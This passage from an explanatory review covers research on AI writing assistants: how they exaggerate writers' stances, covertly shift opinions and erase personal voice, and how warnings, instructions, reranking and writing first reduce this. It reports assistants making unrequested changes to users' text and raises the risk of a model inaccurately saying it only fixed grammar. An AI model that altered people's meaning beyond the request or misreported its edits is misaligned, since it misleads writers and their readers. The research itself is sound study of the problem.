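The assistant corrects a false impression in one apology and creates one in the other. Recipients who see only the finished apologies can't distinguish the two cases, and neither can researchers who measure only how warm a message seems. Researchers would have to ask writers how they felt before they started, then compare their answers with what recipients inferred from messages written with and without help.

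Studies could also vary the explanation for using AI. Neither Khadpe and colleagues' label nor the percentages Nakano and colleagues showed their readers included a reason. A note such as "English is my second language, so I used AI to check the wording" might preserve much of an apology's value, because the recipient would know what the sender did themselves.

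## Whether the influence can be reduced

A note explaining how AI helped may make an apology easier to judge, but it doesn't change the text. Researchers have tried to reduce the assistant's influence at earlier stages by warning writers, instructing the model, choosing among its drafts, and changing who writes first.

### Warning writers

For *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and co-authors warned some participants about the assistant's bias, either before or after they wrote. Neither warning reduced the shift in opinions. Williams-Ceci says in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* that this surprised the team, because both kinds of warning had protected people against misinformation in earlier research.

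Röttger and colleagues tested more specific warnings with 669 writers. Some saw a pop-up before they edited the AI paragraph and again before they chose between it and their own. Depending on the group, the pop-up mentioned two effects that writers tend to like (seeming clearer and more relevant), two that they dislike (seeming more extreme and less open to changing their minds), or all four. No version significantly changed how often writers edited the AI text or how often they preferred it. Without a warning, writers edited the AI text 23.1% of the time and preferred it 57.8% of the time.

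A small benefit remains possible because the study could have missed it. Each group made roughly 500 choices, enough to reliably detect a change in preference of about nine percentage points or more. That minimum would be somewhat higher if the same writer tended to make similar choices each time.

Warnings can help when people can spot the AI's errors. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked participants to diagnose an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample contained more dark or light cells. An AI gave advice that was consistently wrong for one kind of sample. A general warning about errors and bias made participants less likely to repeat the AI's bias when they later made decisions without its advice. But warned participants still made more mistakes while they had the AI's advice than people who worked alone.

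Someone who distrusts the advice in that task can look at the cells again, but a writer who distrusts an autocomplete suggestion often finds nothing wrong with it, because the bias lies in which true points the assistant offers. Bhat and colleagues found that suggestions often arrive before writers have worked out their own ideas. A cautious writer may therefore have no independent opinion to compare them with. A writer who is warned after finishing the essay would have to guess what they would have thought without the assistant.

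A more useful warning might give writers something to check, such as "All six suggestions so far have criticised social media." It could also offer an opposing argument. Neither research team tested such a warning.

Changing the suggestions can have a clearer effect. UChicago Data Science Institute's *Who gets hired, paid and liked?* describes an experiment in which evaluators wrote with AI suggestions and then offered "Jennifer" a lower salary than "John". The gap largely disappeared when the suggestions stressed analytical ability and confidence, contrary to the stereotype of women. But this replaced one influence with another that the researchers preferred, and an assistant's owner could use the same method for a purpose people would object to.

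### Instructing the model

The simplest change to the assistant is to tell it to preserve the writer's views. Röttger and colleagues tried this in an experiment in which 2,543 readers rated paragraphs by 769 writers. They added 113 words to the model's instructions, explaining that AI assistance makes people seem more extreme, that most writers dislike this, and that the model should not distort the writer's stance.

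Assistance made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme on the 100-point scale without the extra instruction and 6.2 points more extreme with it, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly no improvement to a reduction of about a third. The instruction may have helped a little, but it clearly didn't solve the problem.

The model also lacked information it needed to preserve the writer's level of conviction. It worked only from bullet points, which gave the writer's reasons but often not how strongly the writer would have put them, so it had to guess.

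van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, tested a similar instruction on models that had the full text. Three models revised 300 personal stories under three prompts. One asked them to improve the story while preserving its meaning, another to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone, and the third simply to rewrite it. The table shows the average size of the change across 13 features of style, such as word length and the use of "I", measured in standard deviations.

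| Model | Rewrite | Improve, preserve meaning | Improve, preserve voice | Reduction from asking for voice instead of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | 1.29 | 0.93 | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.57 | 1.45 | 0.97 | 33% |

Asking the models to keep the author's voice reduced the changes by about a third, but most features still moved in the same direction. The choice of model made more difference. GPT-5.4 changed the stories less without that instruction than the other two models did with it.

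The instruction did more to limit what models added than what they removed. It more than halved the increases in emotional words and word length, but reduced the loss of first-person pronouns and function words (such as "the" and "of") by only 10 to 15%. In the Mill Road letter, such an instruction might stop a model from adding "I very much appreciate" but not from cutting "I'm against it". The study had no human revisions for comparison, so a good editor might have made some of the same changes.

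Giving the model a narrow task seems to reduce its influence more than giving it a broad one and asking it to be careful. In the editing study by Abdulhai and colleagues, grammar edits without expert comments changed essays much less than "minimal" rewrites did, although one grammar edit reversed a student's premise.

### Selecting among drafts

Röttger and colleagues had more success with reranking, which means having the model write several drafts and choosing the one closest to the writer's apparent stance.

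1. Using readers' ratings from the main study, the team trained a version of GPT-4.1 to predict how readers would place a paragraph's stance, from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour).
2. They trained another version to read a writer's bullet points and predict how readers would place the paragraph that the writer would have written alone.
3. The writing assistant produced ten drafts from the bullet points.
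4. The system calculated a penalty for each draft and showed the writer the one with the lowest.

If $s$ is the predicted stance of a draft and $t$ the predicted stance of the writer's own text, the draft's excess extremity is

$$\delta = |s - 50| - |t - 50|$$

A positive $\delta$ means the draft would seem more extreme than the writer, and a negative $\delta$ means it would seem more moderate. The penalty is $0.688\,\delta$ when $\delta$ is positive and $0.448\,|\delta|$ otherwise. The weights are the shares of writers who had objected to seeming more extreme and more moderate, respectively. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that $t = 30$ and the assistant has written these three drafts.

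| Draft | Predicted stance | Excess extremity | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22 | +8 | 5.5 |
| B | 27 | +3 | 2.1 |
| C | 34 | −4 | 1.8 |

The system picks C, although B is closer to the writer's stance, because more writers object to exaggeration than to moderation. The formula would also wrongly give a draft at 70 a penalty of zero, because that draft is as far from the midpoint as the writer but on the opposite side. A model working from the writer's reasons would rarely produce such a draft, but a system for general use should also check which side of the midpoint the draft is on.

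Reranking cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4, a reduction of 54.6% before rounding. It relied on fairly rough predictions of readers' average ratings, which were off by 6.15 points for paragraphs and 9.28 for bullet points on new examples. Such errors can partly cancel out over thousands of texts, but the system could still choose badly for a particular letter.

### Why writers liked the selected drafts less

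Writers strictly preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 58.9% of cases without intervention and 48.8% with reranking. Reranking also reduced the AI paragraph's boost to perceived confidence by 27.3%, clarity by 26.9% and knowledge by 16.7%.

The more closely readers associated a quality with extremity, the more of it disappeared when the system selected less extreme drafts (a correlation of 0.72). The same words can convey both the quality and the extremity. If an assistant changes "I'm not sure the closure is worth it" to "The closure is not worth it", the sentence becomes clearer and more confident, but the opinion also becomes stronger. Restoring the doubt softens the opinion but makes the sentence less clear and confident.

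Perceived extremity and clarity may be less closely linked than the experiment suggests. Their correlation is 0.52, so in a simple linear model each accounts for only about 27% of the variation in the other (0.52 squared). Some paragraphs must therefore be clear without seeming extreme. For example, a writer could say "I'm unsure about the closure, for two reasons." The reranking system didn't select for such paragraphs because it penalized only extremity. A better version would also reward clarity, though ten drafts by the same model might not include one that does well on both.

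A company that tests both assistants on its users would see the more faithful one lose about a sixth of its strict preferences. Preference training would also push against faithfulness, since it rewards whatever raters choose. The users who choose the confident draft aren't harmed when it misleads readers, and may gain from it.

Other businesses have different incentives. LinkedIn depends on people wanting to read posts as well as write them, and it has replaced its tool for enhancing posts with a proofreader. An employer that buys an assistant for its staff might care more about accurate briefings than about how much the writers enjoy them.

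### Reviewing changes one by one

Word processors can show edits as tracked changes, which the writer can accept or reject one by one. This gives the writer more control if they use it.

Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, gave students on an American data science course eight AI suggestions for improving a research proposal. Four were deliberately flawed, such as one that cited an invented theory with fictitious references. The researchers randomly assigned the students to three groups. One group accepted or rejected each suggestion, another also wrote a reason for each decision, and the third first chose whether to accept all, some or none. All the students saw the usual notice that AI content can include mistakes.

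| What students had to do | Accepted all eight | Flawed suggestions accepted | Sound suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose all, some or none | 32.3% | not analysed | not analysed |
| Decide on each one | 30.8% | 65% | 81% |
| Decide on each one and give a reason | 15.6% | 41% | 86% |

Just asking students to decide on each suggestion separately made almost no difference to how many accepted everything. Requiring reasons prevented roughly one bad change per student, but the median time among students who didn't accept everything rose from about two minutes to five. Many of the reasons were weak, such as "stronger evidence" for a suggestion that contained none. People would probably tire of giving reasons in everyday email, but it might be worthwhile for a briefing or a reference letter.

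The flaws in this experiment were mistakes that a knowledgeable student could spot. A suggestion to move the council's savings to the top of a letter contains no mistake, so a writer could give a sensible reason for accepting it and still change the letter's emphasis.

Writers can only accept or reject edits one at a time if each edit makes sense on its own. In *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026) trained a model to suggest self-contained changes to individual sentences. The training rewarded edits that preserved meaning, read fluently and made the whole argument more appropriate for a discussion. After several rounds of editing, the result was nearly as appropriate as a full rewrite. This suggests that an assistant can improve an argument's tone without rewriting all of it. But the measure of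 meaning was semantic similarity, which can miss a change of stance. A writer may also have chosen an angry tone on purpose.

Another option is to have a second model check the edits. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, planted one small change of meaning in scientific texts on 80 topics, altering how certain, frequent or precise a claim was. Four AI judges then checked for the change. They wrongly approved the text 23 to 60 percentage points more often when the surrounding prose had also been reworded, even though the altered sentence was identical.

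A short checklist of the text's commitments reduced these false approvals by 24 to 76 points. Some comparisons didn't meet the study's own criteria for complete data and controls, so the exact sizes are uncertain. A writer could similarly list the claims a rewrite must keep before asking for one. For the library letter, these would be the £200,000, the four miles and the opposition to the closure. The list won't reveal a shift in framing unless it also records what the figures are meant to show.

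### Who writes first

*Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can put their own voice back into a draft written by AI. The 81 participants supplied details for tasks such as wedding vows and apologies, a model wrote a draft, and they edited it to match their personal style. They also wrote other pieces without AI.

A program trained to recognise authors by their style compared the texts. Editing moved the drafts about half a standard deviation towards the participants' own writing, but the finished texts remained closer to the AI's style. They also resembled other people's edited drafts more than their own authors' unassisted writing. Participants still felt that the edited texts represented them just as well as the ones they had written alone.

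These people had been asked to restore their own style, so carelessness probably doesn't fully explain the result. They used invented details to protect their privacy, and someone editing real wedding vows might work harder. But the result fits what Röttger and colleagues found, which is that assistance distorts readers' impressions least when the model starts from the writer's own paragraph.

Writing first may also protect the reasoning in a text. Liu, Guo and colleagues (*Borrowed or kept?*, 2026) randomly assigned 900 people to three ways of writing an essay about public policy, and included 659 of them in the analysis. One group had to submit a position and a short outline before the AI panel opened. They then compared the AI's points with their own, noted at least one disagreement, and wrote the final text themselves. Another group used the AI's arguments with minimal changes, and a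 third worked without AI.

On a seven-point scale, blind raters scored the reasoning of people who had started with their own position 0.78 points higher than that of people who had adopted the AI's text. Both groups, and a third that had not used AI, then wrote another essay without it. People who had adopted the AI's text scored 0.38 points lower on this essay than the third group, while those who had started with their own position did not score lower.

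The successful method combined an early commitment with comparison, rewriting and extra effort, so the experiment can't show which part helped. It also measured the quality of the reasoning, not whether the AI had changed anyone's opinion. An early commitment may protect opinions too, because people who have just stated a view may feel bound to defend it. Stating a view weeks beforehand is evidently not enough, since it didn't protect the people Williams-Ceci and co-authors surveyed.

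Using AI only for information or criticism leaves even more of the writing to the person. The best randomised evidence comes from peer review at ICML, where allowing reviewers to use AI for reading and polishing barely affected scores. Criticism can still influence what a person writes, for example if an assistant questions only the arguments against closing the library in the resident's letter.

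### Assistants that imitate the writer

A personalised assistant uses samples of someone's writing to produce suggestions in a similar style. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) found that these suggestions often matched the writer's formality and rhythm, which made them easier to use without rewording. Without the samples, the assistant tended to use generic professional phrases.

Personalisation has limits. After reading a personal statement for graduate school, an assistant suggested "I thrive in dynamic environments where innovation meets impact". The sentence may have matched the statement's formality, but many other applicants could have written it.

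Imitating a writer's style also doesn't correct bias in the content, and it might make the bias harder to notice because the suggestion would sound like the writer's own thought. Bhat and colleagues cite research in which people felt more in control when suggestions reflected their own voice. But the people they interviewed also felt in control, so that feeling is poor evidence that personalisation reduces the influence. An experiment could give two groups equally biased suggestions, using a generic style for one group and each writer's own style for the other, and compare how much their opinions shift.

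### What developers say they want

AI companies publish documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Askell and Carlsmith wrote much of *Claude's constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models. Anyone, including other developers, may reuse the text without permission.

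Some of the aims that developers state for their models suit a conversation better than a text written for someone else. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier version of the spec, describes the default conversational style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful" and says that it can be adapted. Warmth is welcome when a user wants help with a complaint, but it may weaken the complaint itself. Röttger and colleagues found that AI assistance made writers seem friendlier and less angry, but models from three companies had similar effects, so OpenAI's document can't be the main cause.

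These documents are evidence of a company's intentions, but only tests can show how its models behave. In March 2026, after Anthropic had published its constitution, van Nuenen found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 still changed the style of personal stories substantially when asked to preserve the author's voice. GPT-5.4 changed them less, but not negligibly. This doesn't prove that either model broke its developer's rules, because the prompt also asked for improvements and didn't say which changes were allowed.

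A fair test would specify in advance which changes a request allows. A model asked to correct the grammar of the Mill Road letter, for instance, would be allowed to change the punctuation but not the order of the arguments or the strength of the opposition. Outsiders could count the unrequested changes in thousands of such edits and report the rate for each new model. They could also ask the model to list everything it had changed, then check the list against the text. Writers who are told "I only fixed the grammar" have little reason to look for other changes, but an accurate list would at least let them reverse any they didn't want.
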